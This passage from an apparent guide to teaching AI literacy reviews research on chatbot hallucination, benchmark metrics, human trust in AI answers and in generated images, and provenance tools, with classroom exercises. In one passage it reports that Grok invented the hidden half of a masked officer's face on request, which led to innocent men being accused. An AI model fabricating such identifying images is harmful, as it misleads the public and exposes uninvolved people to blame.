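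In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) struck a better balance between answering questions and avoiding errors by keeping the model unchanged and training a separate filter to decide which of its answers to show. A simpler filter, based on the model's own estimate of whether each answer was true, let through answers to 20.2% of trivia questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong. The trained filter let through 30.9%, of which 14.5% were wrong. On a second set of questions, the trained filter did slightly worse than withholding every answer would have, so its training did not carry over reliably.

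In a comparison that matters more to a teacher, they simply told the model how confident it had to be before answering. It still answered 79% of the trivia questions, and 43% of those answers were wrong. The marking was strict about wording, so the true error rate is probably lower. Even so, adding "only answer if you are sure" to a question is a weak safeguard, at least with a model of this size. It also didn't stop DeepSeek-V3 from inventing birthdays.

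Models often carry usable information about whether they can answer a question. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the internal activity of ten small and medium-sized models as they processed questions with no available answer. This activity distinguished those questions from answerable ones far better than chance, yet on average the models still leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable ones. Parts of the model that favour answering acted early, while parts that favour declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. A small add-on program that read the same activity was better than the models at deciding whether to answer. The problem therefore looks partly fixable, so a course should not present it as permanent.

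### How often leading models guess wrong

The models in those experiments are much smaller than the ones behind popular chatbots. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark that covers the larger ones, made by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics, hard enough that only an expert should know the answers. The models have to answer without searching the web, and they are told that declining is better than being wrong. The main score, or index, is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones per 100 questions, so it runs from −100 to 100.

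When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index, at 4.8. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. Soon afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported a score of 13 for Gemini 3 Pro.

A year later, the best models score far higher. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts Claude Fable 5.2 first with an index of 67. This version, from October 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the change in questions makes the rise look smaller than it was. Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the questions correctly. With an index of 67, that means it gets about 12 in every 100 questions wrong, and declines or gets partly right about nine.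 The benchmark doesn't measure the error rate on ordinary questions with web search switched on.

The page also lists a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct (wrong answers, partly right answers and refusals). For Fable 5.2 that is about 12 out of 21, or 57%. A journalist could truthfully report that the leading model has a hallucination rate of more than half, and most readers would conclude that more than half of its answers are false, when only about 12% of its responses are.

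An invented example makes the difference easier to see. Two models each face 100 questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 70 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 21 | 5 |
| Questions declined | 9 | 45 |
| Hallucination rate | 21/30 = 70% | 5/50 = 10% |
| Share of given answers that are right | 70/91 = 77% | 50/55 = 91% |
| Score if a mistake costs 1 point | 49 | 45 |
| Score if a mistake costs 3 points | 7 | 35 |

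Model A has more knowledge, but an answer from Model B is more likely to be true. Which one is better depends on the penalty for a mistake. AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer, which puts A slightly ahead. The two are level at a penalty of 1.25 points, and B is far ahead at three. Someone who looks up every answer anyway might prefer A, because it offers 20 more correct leads, but B is the better choice for someone who can't check.

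A low hallucination rate doesn't guarantee reliable answers either. At launch, GPT-5 had a rate of 81% and Claude 4.5 Haiku a rate of 26%, but when they answered, GPT-5 was right about 44% of the time and Haiku about 42%. Across all the questions, GPT-5 got 39% right and Haiku only 16%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has one of the lowest rates on the current page, 8%, presumably because it declines nearly every question. A learner who sees a hallucination rate in an advertisement should ask how many questions the model answered and how many of those answers were right.

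Rankings also change with the subject. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led at launch in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. The published comparison scales scores within each subject, so it shows which model did best in law but not whether law is harder than health. These rankings are out of date, but a course can still use them to show that the best model overall may not be the best for a given question.

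### Why readers don't notice

Wrong answers do more harm when people can't recognise them, and the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025) tested 301 people in the United States. Each person saw a language model's answers to 40 questions, which were either multiple-choice questions from school and professional subjects or short trivia questions. Without looking anything up, they estimated how likely each answer was to be right.

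One group of 122 people read the explanations that the models normally gave and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were paired at random, the right one had the higher estimate about 59% or 60% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities, which the participants could not see, were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The explanations therefore left out a good deal of the information inside the models about which answers were doubtful.

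The other 179 people read explanations that the researchers had altered. Some were long, some were short, and some contained only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at which they scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare ones. The wording also strongly affected people's estimates, which rose with "I am sure" and fell with "I am not sure".

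People who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers than people who rated it lower. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions.

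Steyvers and colleagues also found that people overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions may explain this. They chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time, and a person used to a chatbot that is nearly always right would guess too high. The choice of questions does not explain as easily why people were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones. The study used older models (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a version of GPT-4o), so the percentages may be different today.

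The experiment varied the length and stated certainty of the explanations, but all of them were fluent. Chatbot users now face the same situation, and when good and bad answers are equally well written, the quality of the writing can't help a reader choose between them. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports that in earlier experiments people trusted well-structured, fluent text more whether or not it was true, and that a confident tone could lead them to overestimate a model.

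Stated doubt could become a useful signal if developers tied it to the model's internal probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, and people's judgements improved. But a reader can't tell whether a particular chatbot's caveats work this way. It would be rash to assume they do, since GPT-6 Astra asked for more evidence about mushrooms with most of its right guesses as well as all its wrong ones.

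### A demonstration for the classroom

The most convincing example of a fluent but false answer is one that learners catch themselves. They can do this by asking a chatbot about a subject they know well, such as their trade, their village or a club they belong to.

Before anyone opens a chatbot, each learner writes six questions and their correct answers. Two should be questions that many websites answer, two should need a specialist source, and two should ask about facts that perhaps one web page mentions. A supporter of a small football club might ask who won the last World Cup, when the club's league began, and who scored in a regional final in 1987. Learners should avoid private details about living people. They then put each question to the chatbot in a new chat, with web search switched off if the product allows it, and count the right answers, wrong answers and refusals.

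If the account by Kalai and colleagues is right, most of the mistakes should be on the obscure questions. It is worth asking one of those questions three times in separate chats. If the answers differ, as the three birthdays did, the model is guessing, but identical answers don't prove that the answer is correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake.

The second half of the exercise is more important, because without it learners could conclude that false answers are easy to spot. Learners swap answers with a neighbour who doesn't know the subject. The neighbour rates how likely each answer is to be right, from 0 to 100, before being told whether it is. People who have just noticed a silly mistake about their own club will probably find that they can't spot the one about their neighbour's beekeeping.

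Association for Psychological Science's *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence* suggests a quicker version for psychology classes. Small groups ask a chatbot two questions on settled topics and two on debated ones, have it rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100, and plot confidence against accuracy. This is a good way to show that a chatbot's confidence is not the same as its accuracy. But four points are too few for a useful graph, and debated questions have no agreed answer to score against. A teacher can fix both problems by pooling the whole class's results and using only questions with known answers. The column gives no results from classes that tried the activity.

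If a current chatbot gets nearly everything right, the teacher should say so and record the score, because a class that sees 55 right answers out of 60 has learned something true about the tool. It is also sensible to bring saved mistakes, mixed with saved right answers, and to label each with the date and the model's name.

The exercise can also frighten people. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and showed them an example of a hallucination. Of those who used chatbots, 49% reported that hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. After seeing the example, one participant wrote that "now every answer AI has ever given me makes me feel insecure". The researchers relied on self-reports from volunteers they recruited largely through a university and LinkedIn, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. But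 a teacher who shows only one shocking mistake may lead students to rely on AI too little. Showing the full count for the class, including the right answers, should help.

### Two things not to teach

Language models can be right for reasons other than luck, although learners are often told that they can't because they "only predict words." That phrase is a fair description of how most models write, but people also produce one word at a time, as Kalai and colleagues point out. Accuracy depends on how the model's word probabilities come about. If its training text stated a fact thousands of times, the probability it gives to the right word has a sound basis. Luck can't explain how Fable 5.2 correctly answers 79% of a set of expert questions from memory.

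Learners also stop believing the shortcut the first time they see a chatbot answer a hard question correctly. A better explanation is that the model writes just as fluently whether its training text contained a fact many times or never. This allows for correct answers and gives learners a reason to be more careful with obscure names, dates and figures.

The other mistake is to teach that an answer with links has been checked. Web search reduces hallucinations, according to several studies that Kalai and colleagues cite. But it doesn't remove the incentive to guess when it finds nothing useful, and it may not help with a miscalculation. A model can also search for the wrong thing. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a question about "MCP" (Model Context Protocol, a technical standard). A model that doesn't know the term might search for "Multi Client Persistence". The resulting links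 could be genuine but irrelevant to the question.

Ryser and colleagues report earlier findings that people trust answers more when they include references, even ones the model made up, and that this trust typically falls once people check the references and find them inaccurate. A teacher can show this with two printed answers to the same question, a correct one without links and a false one with three. The class votes on which to believe and then opens the links. Anyone who can't find the chatbot's claim on the linked page should treat the answer as if it had no link.

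## Teaching what a generated image can and cannot show

Someone who has learned to distrust a fluent paragraph may still accept a picture as proof. People have better reasons to trust photographs than to trust good prose, so a course should begin with those reasons and then show how far image generators have weakened them.

### Why a photograph is evidence

A photograph records light from the scene on film or a sensor. The photographer decides where to point the camera, but what appears in the frame depends on what was there. A photograph of chanterelles will also show the webcap growing behind them, even if the photographer never noticed it. A painter has to notice or imagine the webcap before painting it, so a painting is more like testimony.

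People have altered photographs for almost as long as they have taken them, but for most of that time a convincing fake took skill, equipment and hours of work. Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) notes that people trust video and audio partly because they have been so hard to fake. A deepfake is a recording generated or altered with AI, typically to show a person doing or saying something they never did.

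In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings also make people's word more reliable. US President Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, and his aides repeated the denial. In 1974, a tape from his own office revealed that he had ordered the CIA to interfere in the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. Rini thinks a less visible effect matters more: people who know that someone may have recorded an event have a reason to describe it truthfully. Both effects weaken if anyone can fabricate a recording.

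Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, argues that recordings have never been trustworthy on their own. People have doctored them throughout history, and viewers can rely on a news photograph because the people who take, edit and publish such pictures follow rules and punish those who break them. This is probably the better account of why a newspaper's photograph deserves trust. It also gives learners a reason to find out who published a picture and what the publisher would lose by faking it. It gives them little reason to trust a picture from an anonymous account.

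### How much a picture should change a belief

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, the philosopher Don Fallis (2020) argues that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry, and the argument extends to photographs. Let *S* be an event and *R* the appearance of a picture that seems to show it. The amount of information depends on the ratio P(*R* | *S*) / P(*R* | not *S*), which compares how likely such a picture is to appear if the event happened with how likely it is to appear if it didn't. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the new odds that the event happened are the old odds multiplied by this ratio.

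Suppose there is an online rumour that a bridge has collapsed, and one in five such rumours is true, so the odds are 1 to 4. A photograph of the wreckage appears with 50% of true rumours and 0.5% of false ones. It is therefore 100 times as likely to appear with a true rumour as with a false one, so seeing it changes the odds to 100 to 4, a probability of 96%. If easy faking raises the 0.5% to 25%, the photograph is only twice as likely to appear with a true rumour, so the odds become 2 to 4, a probability of 33%.

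Learners who dislike odds can count rumours instead. In an example with 1,000 rumours of a collapse, 200 are true, and 100 of those come with a photograph. When faking is hard, only four of the 800 false rumours come with one, so 100 of the 104 photographs show a real collapse. When faking is easy, 200 of the false rumours come with a photograph, so only 100 of the 300 photographs show a real collapse. The genuine photographs are the same in both cases, but a viewer who can't tell them from the fakes has to trust every photograph less when faking is easy.

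Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, agree that fakes reduce the information in photographs but doubt that the threat is serious. They compare photographs with animal signals. Harmless milk snakes copy the bright stripes of venomous coral snakes, which makes the stripes a less reliable sign of venom, but such signals can remain informative despite a good deal of mimicry. They argue that photography also has its own safeguards: most people who share photographs want accurate ones, cameras work largely automatically, faking a picture takes more effort than taking one, and fakers risk punishment.

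The difficulty of making a fake is a weaker safeguard than it was in 2022, when a convincing deepfake needed a graphics processor, editing skills and plenty of source material. Anyone can now get a realistic still picture by typing a sentence. The other safeguards still count, and they explain why the 25% in the example doesn't apply to every photograph. Hardly anyone would bother to fake a picture of a cousin's birthday cake, but disasters, crimes and politicians attract fakers because so many people will share the result. Learners can do without the formula if they remember to ask how likely they would be to see the picture if the event hadn't happened.

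A picture can justify a precaution even when it is too weak to establish a claim. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, someone posted a generated image of severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, stopped trains until inspectors had checked the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). A 33% chance that a bridge is broken is far too low to report the damage as fact, but even a much smaller chance would justify stopping a train.

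### Generated, edited and "enhanced" pictures

No camera recorded any part of a wholly generated scene. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites fact checks of generated pictures that showed aircraft landing at a burning airport in Beirut and Jeffrey Epstein beside a pool with prominent people. Such a picture is evidence that somebody asked a program for it, but it doesn't show that the scene took place. This is also true of pictures that weren't meant to deceive, such as the generated shaggy mane mushroom in Google's search results.

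Inpainting replaces one area of a photograph, such as a face or a phone screen, and matches the new part to its surroundings. These edits are hard to catch because most of the picture is genuine. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) reports that players of Microsoft's "Real or Not" quiz recognised inpainted pictures less than half the time. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) cites reports of customers who allegedly sent sellers AI-altered photographs of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds. A crowd can also be added to a photograph of a real street, so confirming that the street and the shopfront exist doesn't establish that the crowd was there.

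An "enhanced" photograph is the most deceptive of the three, because people think enhancement reveals what was already in the picture. Suppose a face in a security video is 20 by 20 pixels, and a program enlarges it to 200 by 200. The camera recorded 400 pixels and the new picture has 40,000, so the program supplies about 99% of them. Many different faces would have produced the same 400 pixels. The program generates one that looks plausible given the pictures it was trained on, and the result is sharp whether or not it resembles the person.

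In January 2026, a masked immigration officer shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Social media users asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the mask in a still from a video of the scene. The mask hid the lower half of the officer's face, so Grok had to invent that part. The resulting image spread along with a name, and people accused at least two men with that name who had nothing to do with the shooting.

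Checking the origin of such a picture could even mislead a careful learner, who might confirm that the video, the place and the date were real and then trust the face too. A better test is whether the detail that matters came from the scene, rather than whether AI has altered the picture, because phones routinely process the photographs they take. Identifying a person therefore means going back to the original frame and accepting that it may be too blurred to identify anyone.

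### How well people spot generated images

Studies that pool many experiments find that people's accuracy at telling real images from generated ones is close to what guessing would give. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Its preprint, *As good as chance*, reports that people judged 53% of images correctly, with a margin of error from 42% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%. For faces alone, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) found 56% accuracy across 36 studies.

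About 12,500 people, far more than in a typical experiment, played the "Real or Not" quiz over eight days in August 2024. They made some 287,000 judgements and got 62% of them right, doing best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes. But about two-thirds of the pictures they saw were generated, so a player who called everything generated would have scored about 67%. A teacher can tell little from a score without knowing what share of the pictures were generated.

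People have done much better in some tests. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), 34% of 15,205 participants judged at least nine of their first ten pictures correctly. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 1,667 adults were right 85% of the time when judging real portraits and generated versions of them. Accuracy fell from about 88% for people in their twenties to 66% for people in their sixties. The general claim that nobody can tell generated images from real ones any more is therefore false, and learners who do well on an easy set will know that.

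Tan and colleagues' study is a better guide to current pictures because it used stronger generators and the kind of photograph people send in consumer disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and parcels on doorsteps. Each of 136 people without forensic training judged ten real photographs and ten generated ones. They were right 64.8% of the time overall. They recognised as generated 48.5% of the pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% of those from Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max, the two strongest generators, which is no better than guessing.

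The odds rule can be used with these results to calculate how much a hunch should count as evidence. Participants judged 64.2% of the real photographs to be real, but also 34.6% of the generated images. "It looks real to me" therefore multiplies the odds that a picture is a real photograph by about 1.9. If a fake would have come from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the factor is only about 1.2, which raises a 50% probability to about 55%. The viewer usually doesn't know which generator a faker would have used.

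### Why visual cues go out of date

Developers can see the mistakes in generated pictures too, and they train later models to avoid them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows the pictures four generators made from the same request for a person presenting a diagram of cell division in a meeting room. The pictures become much more realistic from the oldest (March 2022) to the newest (November 2025).

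Style is also an unreliable cue. Roca and colleagues suggest that people have learned to recognise the polished, studio-like look of images from well-known generators. A faker can avoid that look by asking for an amateur snapshot.

Testing a class on pictures from a weak generator is as misleading as testing it on old ones. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, people recognised 93% of the pictures from Qwen-Image-Plus as AI-generated, nearly twice the share for Gemini-3-Pro-Image.

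Everyday experience similarly misleads people about how well they can spot generated images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people remember the fakes they caught but don't notice the ones that fooled them. Someone who says they can always tell therefore has no way of counting their mistakes.

Looking for longer doesn't seem to help much either. When Tan and colleagues sorted the judgements by speed, the fastest fifth, which typically took about 12 seconds, were right 72% of the time, and the slowest fifth, which took about two minutes, were right 61% of the time. Hard pictures probably take longer to judge, so this doesn't show that careful looking does harm. But a person who is still undecided after half a minute should probably stop inspecting the picture and look for its source.

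A visible fault, such as nonsense lettering on a shop sign, is still a good reason to doubt a photograph. But learners have to stop assuming that a photograph is real because they can't see anything wrong with it.

### What training does to trust in real photographs

Training can raise the number of fakes people catch without making them any better at telling fakes from real photographs. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people about five minutes of training. The trainees were shown faults in generated faces, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and then practised on ten faces with feedback. Among people with ordinary face-recognition ability, those who had trained recognised 51% of generated faces as fake, compared with 31% in a separate untrained group.

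Despite this apparent success, the trained group still couldn't tell real faces from generated ones better than chance, so they must have been calling about half the real faces generated as well. Untrained people tended to answer "real", and the training removed that tendency. When Gray and colleagues showed a real face and a generated one side by side, ordinary trained viewers picked out the generated one 48% of the time. Super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces, beat chance after training. The faces came from StyleGAN3, an older type of generator. University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces* leaves to future research whether the effect lasts.

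Kamali and colleagues report a better outcome. They tested 32 US intelligence analysts on 40 pictures before and 40 after a half-hour session with an expert, who showed them both real photographs and generated ones and warned against relying on any single cue. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14 points, although the uncertainty range runs from about 1 point to 28. The study had no untrained group of analysts for comparison, so practice may explain some of the improvement. But this is less likely because Tan and colleagues' participants didn't improve over 20 pictures without feedback.

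Such a result is unusual. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which people became nearly 20 points better at recognising generated faces but 5 points worse at recognising real ones. Somoray et al. (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, found that attempts to improve detection had mixed results.

People are often suspicious enough of images before any training. Participants in *Characterizing Photorealism* at first called 63% of pictures fake. Tan and colleagues' participants rejected 35.8% of the real photographs and 51.3% of the real receipts. In the "Real or Not" quiz, the three pictures players misjudged most often were all real. Only 12.6% of answers were right for the most misjudged one, a photograph of US troops in Afghanistan in which a fast shutter had frozen the helicopter's rotor blades. A course that adds to this suspicion could lead a shopkeeper to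 refuse customers' genuine receipts.

An hour-long course shouldn't spend its time teaching learners to spot faults in generated images. A few minutes with a mix of current generated pictures and odd-looking real ones should be enough to show them that they can mistake either kind for the other.

### What a provenance record shows

A provenance record is signed data or a hidden mark that records how someone made a picture and with what tool. It is more promising than a list of visual faults to look for because it doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight.

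The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Products often display these records as "Content Credentials". A camera or editing program that follows the standard records which device or program handled the picture and what it did. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. The viewer's software uses a matching public key to check who signed the record, and recomputes the hash to check that the picture hasn't changed since.

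A valid record shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact file. It can't show that the caption is true, that nobody staged the scene, or that the camera wasn't pointing at a screen. It is also only as reliable as the device that signs it. In 2025 Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user got the camera to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

With Google's SynthID, the generator adjusts the picture in a pattern that people can't see but a matching detector can find. The pattern usually survives cropping and compression. If the detector finds it, a tool that uses SynthID generated or edited at least part of the picture. That doesn't show that the event pictured is invented, because someone may have used the tool to brighten a genuine photograph.

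A missing signed record shows almost nothing about whether a picture is genuine. Many cameras don't write these records, screenshots discard them, and many websites strip them from uploaded pictures, so most genuine photographs in circulation have none. Many fakes have none either, because people can run downloadable generators that add no mark. A teacher should show learners a generated picture for which a checker reports "no AI mark found", because they will be tempted to treat that result as proof that a picture is genuine.

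New laws should make marks more common. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required developers of image generators to mark their output in a form that software can detect, with some extra time for generators already on the market. People who use AI professionally must also disclose deepfakes. The Act's exemption for private use also applies here, so someone who posts a fake picture of a bridge for fun does not have to label it. China has required both visible and hidden labels since September 2025. A California law, with a start date of August 2026, requires developers of the largest generators to mark their pictures and offer a free tool for detecting them.

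These laws create a new risk for learners. As honest people label generated pictures more often, it becomes more natural to assume that an unlabelled picture is real, but someone faking a picture has a strong reason to leave the label off.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Some chatbots can check a picture for a provenance record. Google's Gemini app, for instance, can look for a SynthID mark, and finding one is good evidence that someone used AI on the picture. Without such a tool, a chatbot can only judge the picture by how it looks, as a person would.

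Tan and colleagues gave their pictures to four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Kim and colleagues gave 198 portraits to 19 models, the newest from July 2026. The mistakes went in opposite directions:

| Who judged | Pictures | Real photos called generated | Generated pictures called real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people (Tan and colleagues) | Objects and scenes; fakes from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 35.8% | 51.5% |
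| Four chatbot models, average (Tan and colleagues) | The same kind | 0% | 94.1% |
| Adults aged 20 to 69 (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 1.5% | 12.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 22.7% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Kim and colleagues) | Portraits | 68.2% | 3.8% |

A model's verdict that a picture is real or generated can be very reliable or almost useless, depending on the model. If half the pictures are real, a verdict of "generated" is right 98% of the time from GPT-5.6 Sol but only 59% of the time from Claude Opus 4.8, which called most real portraits generated. When the fakes came from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the four models in Tan and colleagues' test called almost everything real, so their "real" verdicts were nearly worthless. A person at home sees only the one verdict and can't tell which of these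 tendencies produced it.

The best models beat young adults on the portraits. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 92% over repeated runs, against 88.5% for people in their twenties, and newer models may well do better. But the fakes in that test came from generators of July 2025, a year older than the models that judged them. In Tan and colleagues' test, models did badly on images from generators about as old as they were. A learner with a suspicious picture from this week is in a situation closer to Tan and colleagues' test.

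A model's answer about a picture can also change from one attempt to the next. Kim and colleagues ran their test six times with different labelled examples at the start, and on average a model changed its answer at least once on about a quarter of the pictures. A chatbot's stated confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether its answer is right, either. In Tan and colleagues' test, all four models were less accurate when they reported more confidence, while people were more accurate when they were more confident.

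Programs built to detect generated images can do much better under good conditions. Microsoft's researchers report that their own detector is right more than 95% of the time. Kamali and colleagues warn that such programs often miss pictures from new generators and lose accuracy when a picture has been cropped, compressed or resized, which happens routinely on social media. A detector's result is a reason to investigate further before accusing anyone.

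### When someone calls a real recording fake

Easily made fakes also help people who want to disown genuine recordings. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". People can benefit from it even when nobody has made a fake, as long as their audience knows that fakes exist.

The tactic of casting doubt on a real recording is older than good image generators. Rini describes how, in 2018, Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter who had recorded their conversation on a phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice perhaps sounded familiar, but claimed he could not recognise it from outside his body. The public was unconvinced, and he soon had to resign. An official in the same position today could claim that the recording was made with AI.

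In September 2025, US President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing a bag out of a White House window was probably AI-generated. The White House had already told reporters that the video showed a contractor doing maintenance. Trump also said that blaming AI would be an option if something really bad happened.

The odds rule for photographs also applies to denials. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people deny an embarrassing recording 90% of the time when it is real and 99% when it is fake. A denial then multiplies the odds of a fake by only 1.1, so it should barely change anyone's mind. It deserves more weight if it includes something others can check, such as the unaltered original or proof that the person was in another city.

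Teachers can unintentionally make false denials easier. If students learn that "you can't believe any picture now," a guilty person can more easily convince them that a genuine recording is fake. When someone says "that's AI," learners should ask who is making the claim and how they know, just as they would with the picture itself.

### Finding where a picture came from

The best evidence about a picture usually comes from outside it. Lateral reading, which means leaving a page to see what independent sources say about it, works for pictures as well as for text. With a picture, the first step is to find the earliest copy.

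A reverse image search takes a picture instead of words. The search service computes a compact description of the picture, compares it with the pictures in its index, and lists pages that contain the same picture or a similar one. Google Lens and TinEye both do this for free, and TinEye can list the oldest results first. If a photograph of "today's" bridge collapse was already online in 2019, it shows an earlier collapse. This catches genuine photographs with false captions, which nobody could detect by looking for AI faults. An older copy can also reveal what an editor added or removed.

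If a reverse image search finds no earlier copy of a picture, that proves little about whether the picture was generated, because a photograph taken this morning would have no earlier copy either. The date in the results may be the day the search service found the page, which can be long after the picture first appeared.

Next, learners try to find out who took the picture. A named photographer can say where they stood and may have more frames from the same minute. A news agency has a reputation to lose, as Habgood-Coote's argument would suggest. "Seen on a group chat" doesn't identify a source, and learners should count their failure to find one as a result.

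The next step is to look for other records of the event. In the example with easy faking, the photograph left a 33% chance that the bridge had collapsed, or odds of 1 to 2. Suppose the highway authority now closes the road and announces a collapse, which is 50 times as likely if the bridge is down as if it isn't. The odds become 50 to 2, a 96% chance. A thousand reposts of the original photograph would add nothing, because they all depend on the same source. A lack of other records is also evidence when there should be many. Many people would photograph a bridge collapse in a city centre at noon, so if nobody else has posted a picture an hour later, the rumour is probably false.

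Even a genuine recording covers only what happened while the camera was running. Abraham Zapruder's film of John F. Kennedy's assassination in 1963 helped investigators sort out conflicting witness accounts. But Rini mentions a theory by the journalist Max Holland that the first shot came before Zapruder started filming, and that investigators went wrong by trying to fit all three shots into the film.

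Learners can practise on four pictures: a new generated scene, an edited photograph, an old photograph with a false caption, and a genuine photograph that looks odd. For each one, they write down the earliest copy they found, who took the picture, and one independent record of the event. They may answer "I don't know". The odd-looking genuine photograph helps identify learners who reject every picture.

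The search might lead the person with the mushroom to a photograph on a mycological society's page that names the photographer, the place and the expert who identified the specimen. That photograph would establish what a chanterelle looks like, but not whether the person's own mushroom is one.

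## Teaching that reliability depends on the subject and the task

Nobody has time to check every answer thoroughly, so learners need some idea of which answers are likely to be wrong. Most people try a new tool a few times and trust it if it does well. That is a sensible way to test a kitchen scale, but it works badly for language models because success at one task can be poor evidence of success at another that looks much the same.

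### What people conclude from one good answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan measured how people judge a model from a single answer. Participants first estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks that included school subjects, law and reasoning puzzles.

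For most pairs of questions picked at random, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, they seemed to treat the model like a person. Someone who can answer university physics questions can almost certainly do primary-school sums, and people may expect the same of a model.

Llama-2 70B, one of the models in the study, often broke this rule. It solved an economics problem about income and saving but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It correctly answered a question about what David Hume thought morality was based on, but failed to identify which of two very short stories described something clearly wrong. It also solved a problem about three football players swapping positions, then failed a nearly identical one. In each case, people who saw the right answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

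A better model can therefore do worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. A user soon learns that the first model fails at anything beyond arithmetic, and uses it only for that. But the user sees the second model handle multivariable calculus and trusts it with all mathematics. If a third of the questions are about single-variable calculus, the second model will get a third of its answers wrong, while the first will make no mistakes on the arithmetic it is given.

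To look for this effect in real models, Vafa and colleagues scored eight of them on how closely their performance matched people's expectations. In the score, *b* is the probability a person gives to the model answering correctly, and *α* is how many times worse it is to trust a wrong answer than to miss a right one. A right answer adds *b* to the score and a wrong one adds *α*(1 − *b*), so the score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubtful about wrong ones. A person with these priorities should use the model only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). The same rule applies to eating the mushroom, where *α* is the harm of a poisoning divided by the value of the meal.

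When *α* was 1, which means using the model whenever it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. When *α* was 99, which requires 99% confidence, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, and the small model Alpaca scored highest, at 0.392.

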